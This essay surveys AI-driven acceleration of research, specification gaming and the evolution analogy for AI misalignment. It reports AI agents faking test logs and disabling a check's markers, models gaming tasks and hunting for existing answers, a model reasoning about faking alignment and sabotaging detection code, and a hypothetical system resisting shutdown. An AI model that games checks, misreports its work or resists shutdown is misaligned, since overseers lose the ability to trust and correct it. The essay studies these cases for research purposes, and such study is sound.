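All of these numbers are evidence that AI is improving faster, but none directly measures how much faster. People can be poor judges of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Writing more code also doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries. The hundredfold increase shows that OpenAI found the models worth using, but it is weak evidence of what they achieved, and a share that starts near zero can grow a hundredfold and still be small.

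#### An estimate of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, tried to work out whether the feedback is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, meaning that progress would speed up even if companies added no people or computing power. In their model, this requires the product of three numbers to be greater than 1:

- The return to research: how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. They estimate that both have tripled each year, which gives 1.
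- The effect of algorithms on ability: each time algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, models gain roughly 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.
- The effect of ability on research: how much more research gets done for each point on that index.

The product exceeds 1 if the last number is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

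Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. It was unclear then whether AI made engineers any faster. If productivity has quadrupled since then, the gain per point is 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9 per cent. That is below the threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not currently in a self-sustaining acceleration.

The conclusion depends heavily on the numbers used. The paper uses an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but also cites a 2026 estimate of ten times. A survey of technical workers by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The table shows the product of the three numbers for different combinations.

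| Yearly gain in algorithms | Productivity has doubled | Productivity has quadrupled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the combination of the two high estimates exceeds 1. Even this combination may overstate the feedback, because the table assumes research effort still triples each year, while companies have lately been adding AI labour much faster. A fourfold gain on an engineer's tasks also amounts to less than a fourfold gain in research, because much of research is running experiments.

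The 9 per cent figure could also be too low for recent models, because it is an average over 16 points and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing. If nearly all of the fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 4^(1/8) − 1, or 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore better evidence about the past two years as a whole than about the latest models.

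#### What could stop an acceleration

Even if the product rises above 1, it may not stay there. Suppose a training process has two necessary stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage free would halve the total cost, but AI could not reduce it any further. Some improvements are also limited in size. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then slows.

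Computing power is the most likely bottleneck. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. If new ideas need large experiments, a thousand extra AI researchers may spend much of their time waiting for chips. There is also evidence that many past improvements in algorithms work well only at large scale, so better algorithms might achieve little without more computing power.

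More capable models bring in more revenue, which could ease this bottleneck by paying for more chips. The 15 per cent threshold leaves out this effect. But building data centres takes years, and in the United States local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

Even full automation would not guarantee that progress accelerates. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Each generation could still take longer than the last if the difficulty of making improvements grew faster than the system's ability to make them. In a survey that METR published in 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that progress in effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. Skilled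 general forecasters gave 8 per cent.

If an acceleration comes, it may be narrow at first. The systems in this section improved at tasks that a computer can check quickly, and much of the work of making algorithms more efficient can be checked this way. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve rapidly at such work but much more slowly at tasks like judging which research questions matter. Progress might later spread, for example if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

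## When search finds what its designers did not intend

Suppose an engineer uses evolutionary search to design a simulated robot that walks fast. The result could go beyond what she intended in four senses:

1. An unforeseen route to the intended end: the robot walks fast, but on its elbows.
2. A high score that misses the end: the robot falls over, and the scoring rule counts the fall as speed.
3. Ability greater than the designer's: the robot walks better than any she could have designed herself.
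4. Goals of the system's own: the robot pursues something other than walking.

Search can solve the intended task in an unexpected way, or it can score well without doing the task. The two are easy to confuse, and so is offering an example of one as evidence for the other. Experiments have produced both robots that walk on their elbows and robots that score points by falling over, and neither kind needs goals of its own.

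### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit that worked in a way no engineer had planned. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made up of small logic units, or cells, whose functions and connections software can change. The circuit had to tell apart two tones, electrical signals that repeated 1,000 and 10,000 times a second, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other.

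An engineer would normally time the signals with a clock. Thompson allowed no clock and confined the circuit to a 10 × 10 corner of the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, but the signals take about 100,000 times as long to repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson described each circuit by a string of 1,800 bits and started with 50 random strings. He loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. He then bred the next generation from the higher scorers. After 220 generations, the best circuit was still mostly copying its input to its output. By about generation 4,100, the best one did the task perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. The full 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

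Digital designers use such cells only to produce zeros and ones. The search had no such restriction, and some of the intermediate circuits produced waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The final circuit needed only 32 cells. Some had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them at a constant value. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

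Thompson had hoped for something like this. Engineers restrict how the parts of a circuit interact so that people can understand the design, and he had deliberately left those restrictions out. But the circuit depended on conditions nobody had specified. It worked over the temperature range of the experiment, about 10°C, but made small errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit from the final population did almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

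Evolutionary search often finds solutions that engineers wouldn't, partly because it tends to find whatever is common among the possible designs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' stories of this happening. In one, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. The textbook design makes small corrections to the left and right, which requires a delicate balance between the wheels. Many of the evolved robots instead spun towards the light in loops. Far more control settings produce spinning than produce the textbook movement, so random changes are more likely to lead to it. Spinning also worked better at high speed and coped better with differences between individual robots.

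The elbow-walking robot comes from the same collection. Antoine Cully and his colleagues used MAP-Elites to find many ways for a six-legged robot to walk, so that it could switch to another if a leg broke. Each cell of their grid stood for a different combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the cell for no foot contact would stay empty, but the search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

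### High scores that miss the aim

In 1994 Karl Sims published work on virtual creatures with bodies of jointed blocks, controlled by simple neural networks. In his first attempts to evolve walking, he scored creatures by their average speed during ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. Falling turns height into speed without legs or coordination. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle on the ground before timing began.

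Sims's swimmers found a different loophole. By twitching small body parts very fast, they built up errors in the simulated physics that pushed them through the water. After he corrected the simulation, the search produced creatures that really swam. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* presents some of the earlier failures as "bloopers".

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated measure while missing what the designer wanted. Correcting the measure doesn't always end it. Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jumped, and first scored them by how high their centre of gravity got. Some scored well by being tall and standing still. He then scored them by how far their lowest block rose from the ground, and some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold. They had evolved a heavy head on a long pole, and as they toppled head first, the foot of the pole swung into the air.

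In another of Lehman and colleagues' stories, a program called GenProg evolved repairs for faulty software and scored each repair by the number of tests the software then passed. One task was to fix a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly, and the tests checked that the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In a different experiment, the tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, after which it and all the other variants received perfect scores.

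Whether a result is a clever solution or a failure depends on what the designer wanted. Christian Gagné and his colleagues evolved an optical system twice as good as designs that earlier researchers had thought were probably the best possible. The system met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Thompson's circuit succeeded as an experiment in using a chip's physics, but it would have failed as a product that had to work on any chip.

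Natural selection has no goal, so it can't fail in this way, even when a trait spreads through what looks like a trick.

#### Slow only during the test

Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind Avida, wanted to study how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations. To do this, he had to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system paused whenever a mutation occurred, tested the mutant in isolation, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

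Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test always gave the organisms the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

Ofria changed the test inputs to match those in the normal environment. Some tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms then evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow during the test, and if it passed, it could still copy itself faster later. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main population and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

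None of these organisms could plan or deceive. The test removed the mutants that looked fast, so any that were fast but looked slow survived to multiply. The same can happen wherever people repeatedly discard systems that fail an inspection and breed from those that pass.

#### An agent that removed the evidence

The self-editing Darwin Gödel Machine produced a more recent case. Its language model sometimes wrote text that looked like the use of a tool without using one. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* an agent that wrote a false log in which its code passed all its tests, though it had never run them. The log stayed in the text the agent was working from, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

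Zhang and colleagues tried to get the system to fix this problem itself. They inserted markers into the record whenever an agent actually used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding false calls and using real tools throughout. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking code.

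Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 by honest means, partly by removing false tool calls from the model's output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had stopped recording the markers that the check looked for, so the check found nothing even though the model could still invent tool calls. Anyone choosing by score alone would have picked this second agent.

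The edit broke an instruction and earned the top score. It replaced the markers with a tidier format for recording tool calls, and the code comments describe it that way. We can't tell from the edit whether the model was trying to defeat the check or just reorganising the record.

### Choosing by an imperfect measure

A simple calculation shows how much can go wrong even when no candidate exploits a flaw in the test. Suppose each candidate's test score is its true quality, which is what the designer cares about, plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

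Among 1,000 candidates, the best has an average quality of about 3.24. The designer can't see quality, so she picks the candidate with the highest measured score. Scores vary more than quality does, by a factor of √2, so the top score averages 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6. On average, half of this is quality and half is error, so the winner's quality averages about 2.3.

The designer has therefore kept most of the possible gain. A larger search would still help her. With a million candidates, the winner's average quality would be about 3.4, compared with 4.9 for the truly best candidate. With a worse test, she would lose more of the gain. If the errors were twice as spread out as the quality, the winner among 1,000 candidates would average only about 1.4.

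The outcome is very different if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but not negligible. Normally distributed errors almost never exceed 5. In the Cauchy distribution, whose curve looks similar but has much heavier tails, about one value in 300 is above 100. If the errors follow this distribution and quality stays normal, the winner among 1,000 candidates gets its top score from an enormous error. Its average quality is about 0.006, barely better than that of a candidate picked at random. Searching more candidates makes the choice worse, and with 10,000 the average falls to about 0.0006.

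A loophole in a scoring program can act like a huge error in the score. In one of Lehman and colleagues' examples, a team at the University of Freiburg used evolutionary search to play the Atari game *Q\*bert*. The search found an unknown bug that let the player keep collecting points without advancing to the next level. Exploiting the bug raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million, a larger gain than any plausible improvement in ordinary play could produce.

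Heavy-tailed error is less of a problem if quality is heavy-tailed too. If both followed the Cauchy distribution, the top-scoring candidate would win because of exceptional quality about half the time. Designers usually don't know which situation they are in, because the largest errors may not appear until the search finds them.

The calculation also treats the candidates as unrelated. In evolutionary search, offspring inherit whatever earned their parents a high score, so even a small scoring error can build up. Thompson's scoring method initially gave a slight advantage to circuits that just copied the input to the output. The search got stuck on these useless circuits until he corrected for the advantage.

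### Does greater ability mean a departure from intent?

A search can find solutions its designers can't predict and still do what they intended. The designers of self-taught programs such as AlphaGo can't beat them or predict many of their moves, but the programs win, as intended. The designers could predict the result of a game without knowing how the program would reach it.

Go is an easy case because its rules define winning completely, so a program's score closely matches what its designers want. But even in a game, a program can score well without playing well. At a university tournament in 1997, students' programs played a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved program won many games under the tournament's rules by placing a mark extremely far away. The opposing programs tried to enlarge their stored boards to include the new mark, ran out of memory and crashed.

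Greater ability could raise or lower the risk that a system exploits a loophole. A more capable system may find loopholes that a weaker one would miss, but it may also manage the real task where the weaker one could score well only through a loophole. Neither effect follows from the definition of ability, so only measurements can show which is larger.

Failures become harder to notice as systems become more capable, because people can no longer judge the work by looking at it. They have to rely more on tests, which can have loopholes. Thompson could watch his circuit's output, but he never fully worked out how the circuit produced it.

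### How often it happens

We can't estimate from these stories how common specification gaming is. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them as "greatest hits". They didn't count the runs in which nothing surprising happened, which makes the problem look more common than it is. The collection also leaves out any loophole that nobody noticed, which makes the problem look less common.

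The stories show that specification gaming happens in many kinds of search. They also make clear why it happens, which is that a search that runs for long enough is likely to exploit a loophole if the loophole is easy to reach and scores better than solving the task as intended. The stories don't show how often both conditions hold.

Language models are trained using gradient descent, which, like evolution, favours whatever scores well. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured how often models took unintended actions that would earn a high score, testing them in eight situations. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. It could report the problem or invent a summary, which would pass a loose automatic check. In another, a model acting as a sales assistant could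 meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every leading model they tested, mostly from 2025, gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the situations. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The researchers acknowledge that some tasks may have been ambiguous, but in most situations at least one model rarely cheated, which suggests that the intended behaviour was usually clear enough.

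They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. The trained model gamed the tests more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of between 32 and 170 per cent. On average, the rate rose by 43 per cent in non-programming situations and fourfold in programming ones. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, because some models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat before this training.

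Giving models more room to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way cheated more at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, but for three of them the difference could be due to chance. Every model also cheated less with more reasoning in at least one situation.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests combined the features. All the leading agents did about as well as possible on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The gap doesn't measure only gaming of the tests, because an agent that honestly tries to build a working program may also make mistakes that show up only when features interact.

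More recent models still look for shortcuts. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 difficult programming tasks for which a correct solution already existed elsewhere. Nearly every model tried to find that solution instead of writing its own, although Gui had removed it from everywhere the models could look. At least one model did this on 18 of the 20 tasks, and the attempts were most common on the hardest tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8. Gui's method flagged one of its actions, but that action was probably ordinary engineering. The study didn't include OpenAI's GPT models.

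Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments where the answer was available, but he couldn't check this because he had no access to their training. He also chose the tasks for their difficulty, so his results don't show how often the models behave like this in everyday work.

### What reduces it

Once people know about a loophole, they can often close it. In one of Lehman and colleagues' stories, simulated animals had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experiment always presented the two alternately, so some evolved networks ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem. Thompson similarly suggested testing each candidate for his circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that it couldn't depend on the peculiarities of one chip.

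Hiding the checking code from the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents made them cheat less often, but one still got a perfect score of 2.0 by cheating. According to Sakana AI, the researchers caught that agent because the system kept a record of every change in its lineage. A person still had to inspect the record to find what the agent had altered.

Sometimes the best remedy is to remove the opportunity to take shortcuts. Gui cites a report from Cursor, a company that makes programming software, that one leading model had copied existing fixes in most of the tasks it solved. When Cursor cut off access to those fixes, the model's score fell substantially. Blocking access makes the score more accurate but doesn't remove the tendency to take shortcuts, as the attempts in Gui's own experiment show.

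In three situations where honest success was impossible, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues changed the instructions to tell the models that they could skip a task or stop. This greatly reduced cheating by models from OpenAI and xAI, but made little difference to the others or slightly increased their cheating. The change worked best in the task with the missing article, where the cheating rate dropped to 7 per cent for Grok and below 3 per cent for every other model.

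Models were also told directly not to use the particular trick that each situation allowed. All the models then cheated less except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started at a low rate. Cheating in the sales task fell almost to zero. It fell much less in programming tasks with one incorrect test, where models could still write code that gave the wrong answer the test expected. Outside an experiment, this remedy would probably work less well, because the person writing the instructions usually doesn't know which tricks are possible.

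## Did evolution fail to give humans its own goal?

The program that earned perfect scores by deleting its answer files did not want anything. Humans do want things, and natural selection did not reward us for wanting them as such. It favoured genes that left more copies of themselves. People want food, sex, friends, status and often children, and many use contraception, which separates sex from the copying. Some AI researchers treat this as a warning about trained machines. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

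1. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness in our ancestors.
2. Humans mostly want other things, and act on those wants even when doing so costs them fitness.
3. Training an AI system resembles evolution in the relevant way.
4. So a trained AI system will probably want something other than what its developers trained it for.

Genetic fitness here means how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, including the copies it helps its relatives pass on. If evolution failed to give humans the goal of maximizing fitness, that would be a case of inner misalignment, in which a trained or evolved system pursues goals that differ from the criterion that selected it. Unlike specification gaming, inner misalignment could happen even if the criterion perfectly measured the intended goal.

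### Where the argument came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, gave an early version of this argument in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). He imagined creatures that cared only about genetic fitness. They would never have sex with birth control, and they would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food. An engineer who wanted fitness above all might have built something like them, but natural selection produced humans, who care about other things.

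The vocabulary for this question comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search, so it isn't an optimizer, although the person who designed it was. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and the network it produces may sometimes be one too, with its own objective that no programmer wrote.

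Their example is an agent that learns to find the door in a maze. It earns 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward, so training on these mazes can't distinguish them. If someone then puts the agent in a maze with a blue door and some red objects, it may walk skilfully to a red object instead of the door.

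Hubinger and colleagues used evolution to illustrate the idea. Most organisms follow rules of thumb left by selection, but human brains also plan, and the goal of that planning isn't to spread their genes. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call this an "evocative analogy" that they do not expect to survive intense scrutiny.

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) relied more heavily on the comparison with evolution. Soares predicted that at some point an AI system's abilities would suddenly extend far beyond its training, while the good behaviour its developers had trained into it would not. He called this a "sharp left turn" and compared it mainly to apes that evolved into humans, learned to reason about fitness, and invented condoms.

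In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a wide audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases its core. Someone who knew only how selection had shaped our ancestors could not easily have predicted that we would like ice cream, contraception or sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. By the same argument, we can learn little from an AI system's training about what it will want later, when it is powerful enough to kill us.

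### Does evolution have a goal at all?

The obvious objection to the first premise is that evolution isn't an agent and never wanted anything. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, skimmed two textbooks on evolution and found that neither described it as a process that optimizes for fitness, and that they warned against thinking of it as something that acts. Selection tends to make a population better adapted to its surroundings, but which traits are adaptive changes with those surroundings.

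The argument can be stated without the word "goal". *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) gives one such version, though its author rejects the argument. It treats fitness as the counterpart of a loss function, the error that training reduces. The argument is then that humans don't want to minimise that loss, so AI systems won't want to minimise theirs.

This version avoids the objection, but its conclusion is much less alarming. No developer wants a chatbot whose goal is low prediction error or high ratings. Developers want it to be helpful and honest, and they use ratings to train it to be so. A chatbot that cared about its users and not at all about its ratings would be misaligned with its training criterion but a success by any ordinary standard. The gap that should worry people is between the system's goals and its developers' intentions, and evolution has no equivalent of that gap because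 natural selection had no intentions.

The pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre drew nearly this distinction in a debate with the AI writer Jacob Cannell, published as *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). An agent is "selection-misaligned" if a process selected strongly for one thing and the agent pursues another. It is "values-misaligned" if another agent made it and it acts against its maker's goals. Humans can be selection-misaligned with the process that produced them but not values-misaligned with it, while AI systems could be both. TekhneMakre began the debate saying that humans were misaligned with evolution and ended it saying that, strictly, they weren't, but still held that the lesson for AI was the same.

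### Are eight billion people a failure?

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023) also disputed the second premise. Cannell argued that if selection is about making copies, humans are one of its great successes. There are more than eight billion humans, compared with probably fewer than 300,000 chimpanzees. He also argued that if intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that had died out that way, but none are known. Contraception isn't a new threat either, since people have used some form of it for thousands of years.

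In the comments, TekhneMakre objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not they make the population larger. Suppose that half of a population of 1,000 carries a gene that gives its carriers 10 per cent more offspring than the others. The gene also harms the whole group, for example by making carriers foul the water, and at this frequency it cuts everyone's offspring by 10 per cent. If non-carriers would normally leave one descendant each, they now leave 0.9 and carriers leave 0.99. The next generation has 495 carriers and 450 non-carriers. The gene's share has risen from 50 to 52.4 per cent, although the population has shrunk and there are fewer copies of the gene. Selection would continue to favour the gene until the species was in trouble.

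So counting people doesn't measure what selection favoured. Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and species, which is true, but selection among individuals is usually much stronger.

The better test is what people do when they have a choice. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that sperm banks have to pay their donors. If men wanted above all to spread their genes, they would line up to pay the banks instead. Cannell mentions men who donate obsessively and a fertility doctor who committed crimes to use his own sperm, but these cases are famous because they are rare.

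Many people do want children, however. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a safe treatment that prevents every disease by replacing all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it, which would show that parents care about their children and not about their genes. This prediction seems plausible, but nobody can test it.

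The supplement also notes that birth rates are falling. The world average is now about 2.2 children per woman, barely above the 2.1 or so that keeps a population stable. One of Cannell's commenters pointed out that selection can still respond. People who want large families despite contraception leave more descendants, so any genes that contribute to that wish will spread. But this takes many generations, and technology changes much faster.

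In the debate, Cannell compared a single AI system taking over the world to one medieval person doing so by magic. He put the chance that the result would still be reasonably good for human genetic fitness at 50 to 90 per cent, which he acknowledged leaves a high risk of disaster. His optimism depends on there being many AI systems with different goals. In the comments on the debate, he argued that if each system cares about people at least slightly, their other aims will tend to cancel out and the shared concern will remain. That works only if the systems' flaws are independent, so averaging over a million copies of one model would not help, because they all have the same flaws.

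### Is training like evolution or like growing up?

The third premise has drawn the most criticism. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argued that people had matched up the wrong parts. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.) He preferred this comparison:

| In humans | In AI |
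|---|---|
| The genome | The code that engineers write to train and run a system |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained system |

Evolution is missing from the table because engineers do the designing instead. People who built flying machines studied birds and air and then designed wings, rather than breeding thousands of random shapes and keeping those that flew. Byrnes expected engineers to write the learning algorithm for AGI in the same way, and to choose its reward function.

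Byrnes defined the evolution analogy by three features: an automatic search finds the system, the search does most of the design work, and the finished system can think without the search running. Today's language models have all three to a considerable degree. Gradient descent produces inner workings that their developers struggle to understand, and a model can answer questions with its parameters frozen. Byrnes knew that GPT-3 was a partial exception but doubted that a model of that kind would be enough for AGI. His table still fits language models because engineers wrote the learning algorithm. He did not claim that his comparison was more reassuring, and he expected very difficult inner alignment problems either way.

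Quintin Pope (2023) drew a stronger conclusion in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Like Zador, he separated evolution, which shapes how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, from the lifetime in which the brain acquires its wants. Gradient descent adjusts the trained system directly, and Pope had argued in 2022 that this makes a human lifetime a more informative comparison than evolution. Evolution was also unlikely to produce a concern for genetic fitness as such, because our ancestors had no concept of it and so none of them could be selected for caring about it. A language model, by contrast, learns from human text what honesty and kindness are, so training can at least connect those ideas to its behaviour.

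Pope also denied that modern humans are like a system trained in one environment and then moved to another. A child born today learns its habits in a world that already has ice cream and contraceptives. In his terms, ancient and modern people are different "training runs", so their different behaviour doesn't show what happens when developers train one system and then use it in a new environment.

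Defenders can reply that the environment did change while an inherited taste stayed the same. Selection gave us a liking for sweetness when sweet things were mostly ripe fruit, and babies still inherit it. The more general reply is that selection for one thing produced creatures that want another, however many stages came in between.

The comparison with a human lifetime isn't entirely reassuring either, because people don't always come to want what their brains reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a member of their family. They learned to love their families partly because family life was rewarding, but now they care about the people rather than the reward. This is an example of inner misalignment, though most of us would approve of it.

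#### Breeding dogs

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the 2025 book, compares developers, who choose their training data and what to reward, to dog breeders, who choose which animals to mate. Over thousands of years, dogs evolved smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, along with a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Breeding dogs for friendliness to people seems to have worked rather well.

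The essay acknowledges that this has limits. A superintelligent dog might prefer to replace us with better owners. A model can also understand what its developers intend without being motivated by it, as an actor can understand a villain's aims without sharing them. And breeders can select only for what they can observe. Ofria's digital organisms, for example, evolved to look slow only when he tested them.

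#### A narrow channel and a wide one

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and gradient descent differ, but think the difference makes matters worse. Their argument in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the book's supplement, begins with the genome's limited capacity, which Zador also stressed. Our ancestors benefited from seeming to be good friends, but a genome is too small to specify how to fake friendship in every situation. Genes that make people really care about their friends are a simpler solution. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters, which have far more room to store what a friendly person would say in each situation. A model can predict what friendly people say without being friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people say without being drunk.

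This is a good reason not to infer kindness from kind words. It also weakens the original argument. If the two processes differ too much for us to expect AI systems to develop human kindness, our indifference to fitness is weaker evidence of what they will develop instead. The supplement advises using biological analogies with care. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complains that the book barely justifies its crucial claim, that AI systems will end up with seriously wrong goals however people train them. That complaint is fair if we consider only the evidence from evolution.

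### Did our abilities outrun our goals?

In his "sharp left turn" argument, Soares adds that a machine's abilities will improve suddenly and its good behaviour will not keep up. He notes that humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Whatever made our ancestors good at hunting and living in groups turned out to be useful for almost everything.

Pope thinks cumulative culture explains this leap, and he gives some rough arithmetic. If a brain makes two small learning updates a second, it makes about 1.3 billion over a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genome once. In most species, nearly all of this learning is lost when the animal dies. If human culture preserves just one part in 10,000, that still leaves over 100,000 updates per generation. Knowledge could therefore build up about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change.

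The figure assumes that one update in a brain is roughly equivalent to one generation of selection, which nobody has measured. But Pope's main point doesn't depend on the exact number. Vast amounts of what brains learned were lost when they died, until culture suddenly let people pass some of it on. AI developers don't train millions of models only to delete what each has learned, so they can't make a comparable gain by preserving what would otherwise be lost.

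Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly, for example if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data. He expects such advances to be less abrupt than the human advance and easier to study beforehand. Soares had anticipated the objection about culture but did not answer it in his essay. The objection does not challenge the second premise, because culture may explain how people came to make condoms but not why they wanted them.

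Soares also argues for his prediction without relying on evolution. Many tasks reward the same skills, such as forming accurate beliefs and planning ahead, so training on almost any hard task pushes a system towards them. Nothing similar pushes its goals towards ours. Suppose developers train a system to let certain characters switch it off in many games. It complies while it is weak. Once it can plan well, it may notice that being switched off would stop it from finishing whatever it is trying to do, and its trained habit of complying then has to compete with every plan it makes.

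The first half of this is convincing, but the second is less so, because developers also train for good behaviour on many different tasks, and human text contains a great deal about what people value. Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that good values would probably extend further than abilities, partly because judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about. Soares said in advance that he would not count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against his view. This is consistent, since knowing what is right is different from wanting it, but it means that much of what people can observe in today's models can't settle the disagreement.

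### What trained systems have done

Experiments on machines can test whether training a system on a criterion gives it that criterion as a goal, without relying on evidence from biology. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and his colleagues published a demonstration much like the maze with red doors. They trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. Agents missed the coin much less often if it had been in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels.

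In another of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. This resembles the story about sugar, in which a taste that was useful when sugar was scarce persists now that it is plentiful.

These results show that a system can remain competent while pursuing the wrong thing. They don't show that the agents were optimizers in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because that depends on what happens inside a system rather than how it behaves. The CoinRun agents may only have had a habit of running to the right. The researchers also designed the training levels so that the two possible aims coincided, and a small change to the levels largely separated them.

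#### Learning to cheat, and more besides

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what else a language model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers took a model that had finished its initial training on text and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that they knew could be cheated in these ways. One way was to end the program early with a signal that meant success.

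The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. At about the same point, it began to misbehave in ways that no one had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they had it work on a safety project that included a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

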